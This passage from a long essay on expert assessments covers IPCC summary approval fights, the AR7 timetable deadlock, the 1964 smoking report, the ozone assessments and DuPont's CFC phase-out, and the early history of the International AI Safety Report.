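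An approval session usually takes about a week, and many have run over. The scientists who chair the working group put one sentence of the draft summary on a screen, followed by references to the chapter sections that support it. Delegates then ask for changes, such as adding an example from their own region or a caveat that the authors had left in a footnote. An author explains the evidence and says which changes the chapters would support. If nobody objects to the resulting sentence, the chair brings down the gavel and moves on to the next.

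If delegates cannot agree on a sentence, the chair sends it to a contact group, a smaller meeting open to any delegation and usually led by two governments. Delegates and authors try out new wording there and bring it back to the full session, where any government can still object. The IPCC's principles allow a government that cannot join the consensus to have its view recorded, but chairs try hard to avoid this. Small delegations are at a disadvantage because they cannot attend several contact groups at once or easily change their flights when a session overruns.

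The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters. They had written with "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting many natural systems around the world. In Brussels in April 2007, China and Saudi Arabia wanted to lower this to "high confidence". The authors objected that the evidence supported the stronger term, and one of them, Cynthia Rosenzweig, walked out in protest. The sentence stayed in the summary, but without a statement of confidence.

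The authors had used their right of refusal to stop governments from misreporting the strength of the evidence, but they could not make governments report it. The right therefore protects readers better against false statements than against omissions.

### "Discernible", 1995

The best-known sentence from an approval session is the finding of a "discernible human influence" on the climate. The session took place in Madrid in November 1995, with 28 lead authors and 177 delegates from 96 countries. The British meteorologist John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group on climate science, later described it in *Nature*.

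The finding rested mainly on a chapter led by Benjamin Santer, an American climate scientist. The chapter reviewed studies that compared the geographical and vertical pattern of recent warming with the patterns that models predicted for greenhouse gases and sulphate pollution. The match was better than natural variation seemed likely to produce, though the authors were unsure how large natural variation could be.

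Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, wanted the summary to present this evidence as preliminary. A smaller group of delegates and authors worked on the passage, and the full session then argued over the word "appreciable", which the draft had used to describe the human influence. Delegates considered many alternatives before Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, suggested "discernible", which everyone accepted.

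"Discernible" was arguably the more accurate word, even though it sounds weaker. "Appreciable" implies that the influence was fairly large, whereas the studies mostly showed that scientists could detect it.

The more serious dispute was over changes Santer made to his chapter afterwards, in response to comments from governments and scientists and to make it consistent with the summary. Before the Madrid session, the US State Department had asked for the chapters to stay open for such changes. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of "a major deception". He pointed out that the authors had removed several sentences after governments accepted the chapter, including a statement that no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases.

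Santer and about 40 colleagues replied that the changes were scientific and that the chapter still discussed its uncertainties at length. The historian Paul Edwards and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider concluded that Santer had not broken the IPCC's rules, though they thought the rules were unclear. The IPCC's procedures now limit changes after acceptance to minor edits and those needed to make the chapters consistent with the approved summary.

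Requiring chapters to be edited to match the summary is defensible if the authors have already confirmed that the chapters support the summary, because the edits then only align the wording. The requirement can still look backwards, since a summary should follow from the chapters, and an outsider who sees a chapter change after a week of diplomacy has to trust that the authors checked first.

### The missing country groups, 2014

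In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the report on cutting emissions. The authors' draft included figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed each group's emissions since 1970. The total for upper-middle-income countries, which included China, had risen quickly and by 2010 was close to that of high-income countries.

In 2014, several developing countries objected to figures in the draft of an IPCC summary. The 1992 climate treaty had divided the world into developed countries, which took on most of the obligations, and everyone else. Governments were negotiating a new agreement, due in Paris the next year, and rich countries could have used the figures, once approved, to argue that the old division was out of date. Governments could not agree on any version of the figures, so they removed them from the summary. The figures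 remained in the chapters and in the Technical Summary, a longer digest for specialists that governments do not approve line by line.

Governments also cut the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the underlying chapter, complained in an open letter that delegates in the contact group had deleted almost 75 percent of the text. He wrote that they had removed whatever made any single government uncomfortable, including nearly all the explanations and examples.

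*Science* published three responses that July, all by people who had worked on the report. In *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi argued that explaining why emissions are rising requires sorting countries into groups. They wanted researchers to develop better categories and thought the government approval process was badly suited to such politically sensitive material.

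Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha disagreed that politics had simply overruled science. In *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, they pointed out that the choice of country groups was itself debatable. The data in the chapters could also give different impressions depending on the measure. Upper-middle-income countries had nearly caught up with rich countries in total emissions, but the median rich country still emitted 13 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person in 2010, against 1.4 tonnes in the median low-income country. A government could reasonably fear that readers would remember only the first comparison. Dubash and colleagues recommended that authors anticipate such readings and present the data in several ways.

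Ottmar Edenhofer had co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx had run its support staff. In *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values*, they compared report authors to mapmakers who set out the possible routes and their consequences, while governments choose where to go. On this view, authors cannot remove values from their work entirely, but they can show how different values lead to different routes.

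Dubash and colleagues have the better explanation of why governments objected, but their argument does not justify the governments' decision to remove the comparison. If one way of grouping countries was misleading, governments should have put a second chart beside the first, as Dubash and colleagues suggested. Its removal deprived the people most likely to read only the summary of information that specialists still had.

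### Does approval dilute the summaries?

The Berlin session is unusual, according to the most thorough comparison of drafts with approved texts, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach, Patrick Freeman and colleagues. They found that government review and approval generally lengthened summaries, by 17 to 53 percent in recent assessments, but shortened politically sensitive passages on which governments failed to agree.

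The researchers followed one summary's revisions through every stage. Its authors made most of the changes before the approval session, in response to written comments, and these changes mainly improved clarity, rigour and explanation. During the session, governments pushed more for policy relevance, a fuller range of examples and finer distinctions in the authors' judgements. Only some summaries became easier to read during revision.

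This is good evidence that governments do not routinely strip the summaries of their substance. But length is a poor measure of strength, because a text can grow by half and still lose its most useful sentence. The comparison also cannot show what authors left out of the first draft because they expected objections. Several of the researchers had helped to run one of the IPCC's working groups, which gave them unusual access to the drafts and perhaps a more favorable view of the process.

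### Can a government disown what it approved?

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it makes the findings hard for governments to reject later. Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, describes the accepted findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise. A negotiator from a small island can quote a sentence to Saudi Arabia knowing that a Saudi delegate attended the session and did not block it. Nobody can use the 1964 report or the ozone assessments this way, because governments did not approve them line by line.

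Approving a summary commits governments less than it seems to, because they can still distance themselves from it afterwards. In October 2018 the United States joined the other governments in approving, line by line, the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but its delegation stated that this did not imply endorsement of the findings. Two months later, at the climate summit in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Governments settled for welcoming its "timely completion". The four countries did not claim that the summary was wrong, which is some support for the argument that approval commits governments to the findings.

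### The dispute over the Seventh Assessment's timetable

Governments can also delay a report. Since January 2024 they have failed to agree on when the three working groups should deliver their parts of the Seventh Assessment Report. They used to treat agreeing on the timetable as a formality. At a session in Lima in October 2025, Antigua and Barbuda's delegation said that governments do not normally negotiate it, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

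Governments are arguing about the report schedule now because of the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The second stocktake ends at a climate summit in late 2028 and is meant to guide the next round of national targets. Dozens of countries in Europe, Africa and the Pacific want all three reports by then. According to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported a 2029 publication date for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions. The article relied on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside intergovernmental meetings.

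The countries that favour 2029 say a compressed schedule would overload reviewers and leave developing countries too little time to study the drafts. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, presents their case sympathetically. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so the compressed schedule would give them less than three years. Some governments also think timing the reports to fit the stocktake would politicise the science.

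Antigua and Barbuda answered that the proposed cycle of about six and a half years was as long as each of the previous two. Zambia suggested keeping the 2028 dates but preventing the review periods from overlapping and giving developing countries more support.

The governments made their sixth attempt in Addis Ababa in October 2026. A contact group led by Brazil and Ireland collected seven proposals and reduced them to four.

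| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and officials go through the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science report would be ready by then. Ministers would still get the other two reports before the summit under options 1 and 4, so the dispute is mainly about which reports governments will have when they negotiate the final decision.

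Governments chose none of the four options. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the session on its last evening and called it a "profound disappointment". Governments had not agreed on a budget either, and the IPCC's money for further work was due to run out at the end of the year.

Governments met again online in the first days of December. The countries that wanted a later timetable proposed a "partial budget" that would have restricted the IPCC's work, a French diplomatic source told the news agency AFP (*Climat : un budget pour le Giec mais toujours pas d'accord*, Boursorama). They gave up after China moved towards the majority. The sum at stake was small, about 10 million Swiss francs for 2027, but it pays for the meetings where the IPCC's volunteer authors do much of their joint work.

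The governments postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so the countries that favour 2029 may get much of what they want without persuading the others. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said the work could continue, but under very difficult conditions.

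Oil and coal exporters do not account for the whole dispute. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* reported that Kenya, with China's backing, asked at the November climate summit for more time and resources so that scientists from developing countries could take part. Kenya has no large fossil fuel industry to protect. The countries that need more time to review a report are often the ones that most need its findings. At Addis Ababa, the session overran and some small delegations had to go home before it ended, so they lost their say in a debate that was partly about their ability to participate.

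The dispute gives the argument for approval some unexpected support. If governments could easily ignore an approved summary, they would have little reason to spend almost three years fighting over whether it appears before or after a summit. But the dispute also shows that a few governments can hold up all the others, because the right to approve a text comes with control over the calendar and the budget, and the IPCC works by consensus. The IPCC's principles allow a vote on procedural questions if consensus fails, but governments have preferred to keep talking.

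When Hundley tried to hurry a panel in 1963, its members stopped him by threatening to resign. The IPCC's authors have no good equivalent of that threat to use against these governments, which want to slow their work down. Several hundred volunteers would find it hard to resign together, and a government that wanted no report before 2029 might welcome their resignations.

### The American withdrawal

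On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering US departments and agencies to stop participating in and funding 66 international organisations. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reports that 31 of them are UN bodies, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate treaty. The White House said many of the organisations promoted "radical climate policies" that conflicted with American sovereignty.

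It is less clear what withdrawal from the IPCC means in practice. *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States* (Pielke, 2026) points out that the memorandum defines withdrawal from a UN body as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". No separate treaty governs membership of the IPCC, which is open to every member of the UN or WMO. The United States could therefore probably return under a later president just by sending a delegation and paying a contribution.

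American delegates approved every summary of the Sixth Assessment between 2021 and 2023, but less than three years after the last approval, the United States announced that it was leaving the panel. This is the hardest test of the claim that approval binds governments, and approval evidently did not bind the next administration. It still had some use, because other governments, American states and courts can point out that the United States agreed to the text at the time.

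Roger Pielke, a political scientist who has often criticised the IPCC, argued that leaving it was against American interests because the United States had backed its creation partly as a check on exaggerated claims. A government that distrusts the IPCC has more reason than most to keep a delegate at its meetings, since any government present can object to a sentence it thinks the evidence does not support.

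The first approval session since the announcement should be in Singapore, where governments will consider a special report on cities. If the United States stays away, it can say that it never agreed to the summary, but it will have no part in deciding the wording, and the other governments will not have to settle its objections.

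## What changed after the reports came out

### Smoking

The 1964 report had its quickest effect on the number of cigarettes Americans smoked. Terry recalled that it led the news on every radio and television station in the country. The public health researcher Kenneth Warner writes in his foreword to the book by LeMaistre and colleagues that cigarette consumption fell by about 15 percent in the three months after the report. Many smokers soon returned to their old habits, and consumption fell by only 5 percent over the whole year.

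Bad news about smoking had reduced consumption once before. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), consumption per adult rose every year from 1950 to 1963 except in 1953 and 1954, when the first findings from animal experiments and large studies of smokers received wide publicity. It then climbed to new highs and peaked at 4,345 cigarettes per adult in 1963. By 2022 it had fallen to 759.

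Cigarette consumption began to fall around the time of the committee's report, but the report's immediate effect can explain only a small part of the decline. In 1970 consumption was still 3,969 cigarettes per adult, so about nine-tenths of the drop came later, when higher taxes, limits on advertising and bans on smoking in public places were also discouraging smokers.

Many doctors had accepted the evidence well before the committee reported. About 60 percent of American physicians smoked in 1949, and 30 percent did by 1964. In a 1954 Massachusetts survey, most doctors already believed that heavy smoking might lead to lung cancer. The report still persuaded some of the others. In a 1965 Oregon survey, 36 percent of the physicians who responded said they had changed their tobacco use in response to the report.

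The American Medical Association was much slower to oppose smoking than many of its members. Its journal had stopped taking cigarette advertisements in 1954, but mainly because drug companies complained that it scrutinised their claims and not the cigarette makers'. After the 1964 report, the association published a brochure that listed "suspected health hazards" and portrayed experts as divided. It also opposed mandatory warning labels, and it took more than two decades to adopt a clear position against smoking. Historians point out that in those years it was fighting Medicare, the government health insurance scheme for older people, and needed the votes of congressmen from tobacco-growing states.

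Polls conflict on how many people believed that smoking caused cancer. In the Gallup surveys described earlier, a minority believed it in 1958 and a large majority did in 1968. But in a 1966 Harris poll, only 40 percent called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, while 27 percent called it a minor cause and a third were unsure. The U.S. Surgeon General's 2014 report dates majority belief to the 1970s. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions, since two-thirds of the people in the Harris poll called smoking either a major or a minor cause.

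Smokers were harder to convince. In a 1966 Public Health Service survey, more than 60 percent of smokers agreed that the link with cancer was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". The committee had spent months working out how to answer that objection, but two years later its answer had evidently either not reached most smokers or not persuaded them. More than half also believed that most people would not be convinced until the tobacco industry itself admitted the harm.

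The industry did not admit it. The companies announced a code of ethics for advertising and appointed a commissioner, a former governor of New Jersey, to review advertisements before publication. He soon resigned, and so did his successor, a former ambassador. According to Terry, who had become a fierce critic of the companies, they also broke a promise to stop using sports stars and sporting events.

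The warning-label law that Congress passed in 1965 also benefited the cigarette companies. The required label, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", was much weaker than the committee's finding that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The same law barred the Federal Trade Commission from any new regulation of cigarette advertising for four years. Observers at the time thought the industry had accepted the label in exchange for that protection. Federal health officials also opposed giving the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. The committee had recommended no particular remedy, so nobody could cite its report to show that Congress had done less than it recommended.

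Two years later a consumer lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded the Federal Communications Commission that stations carrying cigarette advertisements also had to broadcast messages against smoking. The three main television networks ran 1,300 of these messages in 1968. Consumption per adult fell from 4,197 cigarettes in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. In 1971 a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect, so stations no longer had to carry the opposing messages, and consumption rose again for a time. The committee had supplied the facts for these messages, but many smokers seem to have needed frequent reminders of them.

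The 1965 law also required yearly reports to Congress on smoking and health, so the assessment continued after the committee disbanded. In 1972 the Surgeon General's report first identified other people's smoke as a hazard, and the 1986 report concluded that it caused lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. In 1988 Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours. But some states had begun restricting smoking when there was still little evidence that second-hand smoke caused disease. Arizona limited smoking in some public places in 1973, and Minnesota required no-smoking zones in public buildings in 1975. Many non-smokers disliked the smoke and felt that they should not have to breathe it.

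Burney had already blamed smoking for the rise in lung cancer in a little-noticed 1959 article, so comparing that article with the committee's report gives a rough test of how much the committee itself added. Burney published in a medical journal and sent his statement to doctors and state health officers, whereas Terry presented the committee's report to about 200 reporters at a televised press conference. The committee's members were also more independent, and their report was far more thorough. The comparison shows that the finding alone was not enough, but it cannot separate the effect of the committee's authority from that of the publicity.

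### Ozone

The ozone assessments had clearer effects on industry and law, but the order of events is easy to get wrong.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 1985 | British scientists publish their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 1986 | WMO publishes the joint assessment of 1985 |
| September 1986 | DuPont announces support for limits on world CFC production |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires a cut of about 50 percent in CFCs |
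| 4 March 1988 | DuPont's chairman tells three senators that the evidence does not justify dramatic cuts |
| Mid-March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports a loss of ozone over the northern hemisphere |
| Late March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000 |

Governments signed the first treaty before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, and others thought natural air movements might be the cause. On the day of the signing, a research aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile. The magazine C&EN (1988) reported that the aircraft's instruments measured about 500 times the normal concentration of chlorine monoxide, a compound that forms when chlorine destroys ozone. Ozone levels fell sharply at the same point in the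 flight.

Hoffman and Wells write in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons* that scientists also had early evidence of worldwide ozone loss in 1987, but the negotiators did not take it into account. The political scientist Edward Parson (2003) found in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* that researchers did not resolve either question, the Antarctic hole or the worldwide loss, until the year after the treaty.

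The negotiators relied mainly on forecasts of what would happen if emissions kept growing. The United States had even less evidence when it banned most CFC sprays in 1978, because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The Clean Air Act of 1977 required only a "reasonable expectation" of harm, as the sociologist Reiner Grundmann notes in *The role of expertise in governance processes*. Pielke argues in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* that political action came well before consensus. He is right about the observed damage, but the 1985 assessment had already given governments a shared account of the forecast danger.

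The hole also influenced the treaty, although it was not officially on the agenda in Montreal. Before 1985, experts expected a gradual loss of perhaps 10 or 20 percent over a century. The sudden loss over Antarctica made it harder to argue for waiting.

The Ozone Trends Panel then helped make the treaty's limits look inadequate. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, cited the panel when he first said that countries had to go beyond the Montreal Protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The London agreement followed less than two years later.

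DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs is the best-documented case of a company changing its conduct after an assessment. The company had promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop if "reputable evidence" showed that the gases endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. Three senators reminded it of this pledge in February 1988. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Within three weeks he wrote to them again and announced a complete phase-out. He called the panel's report "important new information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

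Heckert gave no deadline in that letter, and company officials said substitutes for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Joseph Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, later committed the company to completing the phase-out by the turn of the century. In 1991 WMO and UNEP reported that ozone depletion was advancing faster than expected, and DuPont moved its CFC phase-out date up to 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) described this as a response to the findings.

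The panel's report very probably explains why DuPont acted that month, since the company's costs, factories and competitors can hardly have changed much between Heckert's two letters. McFarland, DuPont's own scientist, was serving on the panel when Heckert sent his refusal, but the company reversed its position only once the findings were public. The report explains less well why DuPont was willing to act at all, because a company has reason to credit science for a decision that also suits its business.

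### Climate

In 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report, governments agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Developed countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The IPCC still thought the observed warming could be largely natural, so governments had again agreed to a treaty before scientists had established that people were causing the damage.

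The IPCC's reports were only one reason for the convention. *From Science to Policy*, by a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says scientists' warnings, helped by well-timed extreme weather, drew governments into negotiations. Several of those warnings came before the IPCC existed.

In 1997, two years after the IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for developed countries. The United States never ratified it. In 2007 the IPCC raised its confidence that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, but governments failed to agree on a successor treaty in Copenhagen two years later. The Paris Agreement of 2015 followed the next assessment. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but each country chooses its own target.

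Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from roughly 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 35 billion in 2015, and they have risen further since. Grundmann, writing before the Paris Agreement, called bodies such as the IPCC "remarkably ineffective as regards political outcomes". Rising emissions show that climate policies were too weak to offset economic growth, but nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the IPCC.

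The IPCC's influence is easier to trace in particular decisions. At the Paris climate talks, governments asked it for a report on 1.5°C of warming, which it published in October 2018. Within days the British government asked its official climate advisers to reconsider the national target in light of the report. They recommended reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament put that target into law in June 2019. Britain used the assessment to choose a number, much as the parties to the ozone treaty do. But it already had a climate law and an official body to recommend targets, and many countries had neither.

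### Experts, assessments and profits

Researchers have explained the success of ozone policy in several ways. The political scientist Peter Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), credits an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who agree on a problem's causes and on what governments should do about it. He based his account on documents and more than 35 interviews. The ozone network consisted of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries. They collected evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and gained influence where those bodies made decisions. Above all, Haas argues, they influenced the United States and DuPont, whose actions then changed the choices open to every other government and company.

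According to this explanation, the credit belongs to people, and formal reports were only one of their tools. The chemist Sherwood Rowland, who with Mario Molina had first warned about CFCs in 1974, campaigned for years in lectures, schools and congressional hearings. James Lovelock, an early opponent of regulation, told Grundmann that without Rowland's efforts the public and politicians would probably never have taken the problem seriously.

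Haas's thesis is hard to test because the network included officials who already wanted controls. If such officials gain influence and controls follow, the experts may have persuaded the government, or the government may already have been moving towards controls and listened to the experts who agreed with it. The climate case also fits the thesis poorly, because climate scientists formed at least as large a network, with a permanent organisation behind it, and have achieved less.

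Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, puts more weight on the assessments themselves. He argues that even well-known and well-supported scientific claims could change behaviour only after an authoritative assessment endorsed them. The satellite measurements fit this argument. In June 1987 the NASA scientist Donald Heath reported that ozone had fallen by 4 percent in seven years, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The treaty negotiators went ahead without using such findings. The Ozone Trends Panel later reported a smaller loss over a longer period, and DuPont abandoned a major product. The panel had re-examined the measurements behind its figure, while Heath's still needed checking. However, by March 1988 the flights over Antarctica had also strengthened the case against CFCs, so the panel's authority was not the only difference.

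Parson also explains why the cuts went much further than the first treaty required. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a research organisation, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 percent, however much it spent. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50 percent. Both relied heavily on what industry told them, and advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to prove the companies wrong.

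The treaty's technology panel, which governments set up in 1988, got better answers by recruiting engineers from the companies that used CFCs. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, Parson's 2002 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how it worked. Separate groups studied refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses. Each included people who knew the same technology but had different commercial interests, so if one exaggerated a product's merits, another could object. The organisers at first excluded the CFC producers because negotiators distrusted them. The panel repeatedly found that users could make cuts faster than people had thought, and it was usually right or slightly too cautious. Use of the chemicals fell by nearly 95 percent within about ten years.

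Companies lent the panel their best engineers because the Montreal Protocol already required them to halve their use of CFCs and they needed help to do it. The law made the assessment more useful, and the assessment then made stricter laws possible. Parson contrasted this with the IPCC's reports on cutting emissions, whose authors came mostly from universities, research institutes and governments. He thought those reports were too broad to guide policy or help companies reduce emissions. Most companies also faced no price on carbon in 2002, so they had little reason to contribute their experts' time.

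According to Parson, assessments had the most effect when they answered a specific technical question and companies could develop a substitute. Parson developed this explanation from the ozone case, so it fits that case closely. It is harder to tell how much the technology panel added, because companies that had to halve their use of CFCs would have looked for substitutes even without the panel.

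Others think money decided the matter. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont supported international controls because it expected to profit from them. Its two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. The American ban on CFC sprays had left too much manufacturing capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and would be harder for smaller rivals to make. Customers would pay the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but only if governments restricted the cheaper product.

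DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to another American law. US manufacturers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban on sprays, while European companies kept selling CFCs for that use. By 1986 Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, believed strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. That year, 18 months before the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont decided to support worldwide limits. Maxwell and Briscoe regard that decision as the critical moment in the controversy.

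Science as well as profit helps explain when DuPont changed its policy. In the early 1980s, when the forecasts of ozone loss were falling and the Reagan administration opposed new rules, DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because nobody would buy them. In June 1986 Steed and McFarland reviewed the science again, using models and assumptions similar to those in the 1985 assessment. They concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and DuPont changed its policy that September. The higher profits depended on regulation, which the company expected partly because of the science. DuPont still wanted a slower transition than the Environmental Protection Agency did, over 20 to 30 years rather than ten.

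Costs and interests help explain why the three problems turned out so differently. DuPont could sell its customers a more expensive gas that did the same job. The tobacco companies had no safe cigarette to sell, so they advertised brands with less tar and disputed the evidence. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and no single company could lead a switch away from them. In the 1990s some people dismissed the Montreal Protocol as an easy victory irrelevant to climate change. In *Contrasting approaches* (1999), Richard Benedick attributed this view to irritation over the stalled climate talks. He had been the Protocol's chief American negotiator, so he had his own reasons to object to it. But the problem had not looked easy in 1979, when the experts thought the United States could achieve a cut of half at most.

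### What three cases can establish

Nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1960s without the Surgeon General's committee. Comparing the three problems is a poor substitute, because ozone differed from climate in the cost of a solution, the number of companies involved, the sudden appearance of the hole and the design of the assessments. Any of these differences could explain the faster progress on ozone, and three cases are too few to separate their effects. The three cases are also famous, and researchers have written much less about panels whose reports nobody used, so the published record probably makes assessments look more influential than they usually are.

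Comparisons within a single case are more informative, especially over a short period. Heckert's two letters and the 15 percent fall in smoking are good evidence that a report can change when people act. They are weaker evidence of lasting effects, because DuPont might have stopped making CFCs a few years later anyway, and most of the smokers who cut down in early 1964 had resumed by December.

A few cases can also disprove a general rule, even though they cannot measure an average effect. The ozone and climate treaties show that governments can agree on a response without the scientific certainty that some politicians and companies have insisted they must wait for. Certainty has also not been enough to produce action, though some scientists hoped it would be. The IPCC called human influence on the climate "unequivocal" in 2021, and global emissions were higher three years later.

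## The International AI Safety Report

### From an "IPCC for AI" to Bletchley

In 2018 French President Emmanuel Macron said that artificial intelligence needed a body like the IPCC. That December, at a G7 conference in Montreal, France and Canada announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence to bring together experts from universities, companies, civil society and governments. American officials opposed the plan within the G7, arguing that the panel would duplicate work at the OECD and could lead to rules that held back innovation.

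In June 2020 the plan became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, with 15 founding members and a secretariat at the OECD. The United States joined, partly to offer an alternative to China's approach to AI. The partnership's experts worked on separate projects in areas such as data governance and the future of work. They did not regularly assess what AI systems could do or how dangerous they were, so the partnership had little in common with the IPCC. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI.

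The success of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, revived the idea. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an international panel on AI safety. They wanted independent experts to report regularly to governments on what AI systems could do and might soon be able to do. France and Canada had focused mainly on the responsible adoption of AI, whereas Suleyman and Schmidt stressed the speed of progress and its dangers. Both men had financial stakes in AI, and a panel that only informs governments is less of a threat to a company than a regulator is. But their proposal would also have given governments a way to check the companies' claims.

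The AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park two weeks later. The British government proposed an international report on the state of the science, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the IPCC had inspired it. The governments at the summit agreed to support the report, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The British plan involved many countries, as the IPCC does, but gave governments no control over the authors or the text.

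### The editions

| Edition | Published | Experts | Who nominated the advisory panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

Bengio's team had about six months to write the interim report for the next summit, in Seoul. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan had nominated someone from Sony to the advisory panel. He then invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. He wrote that companies had driven most of the recent progress in AI and also did research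 on its risks.

Work on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out at the end of January, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3. In a note under his own name in *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought was out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. The note updated a long report quickly, but Bengio did not specify which assessments o3 had changed.

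In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter "Key Updates". The field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025). The first update covered new capabilities and what they implied for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

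The second full report came out in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the first report's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

### Writers, advisers and reviewers

According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, and the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Bengio, the chair since 2023, chose a team of just over 30 writers. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, who works independently, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria. Each of the three chapters also had its own lead. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had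 held the top two positions under Bengio on the previous edition, helped him plan this one and then became consultants.

Three groups commented on the draft. The first was the advisory panel. Some of its members are much closer to their governments than others. In the January 2025 edition, for example, Germany's nominee worked at a national AI research centre, while those of Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates worked in ministries.

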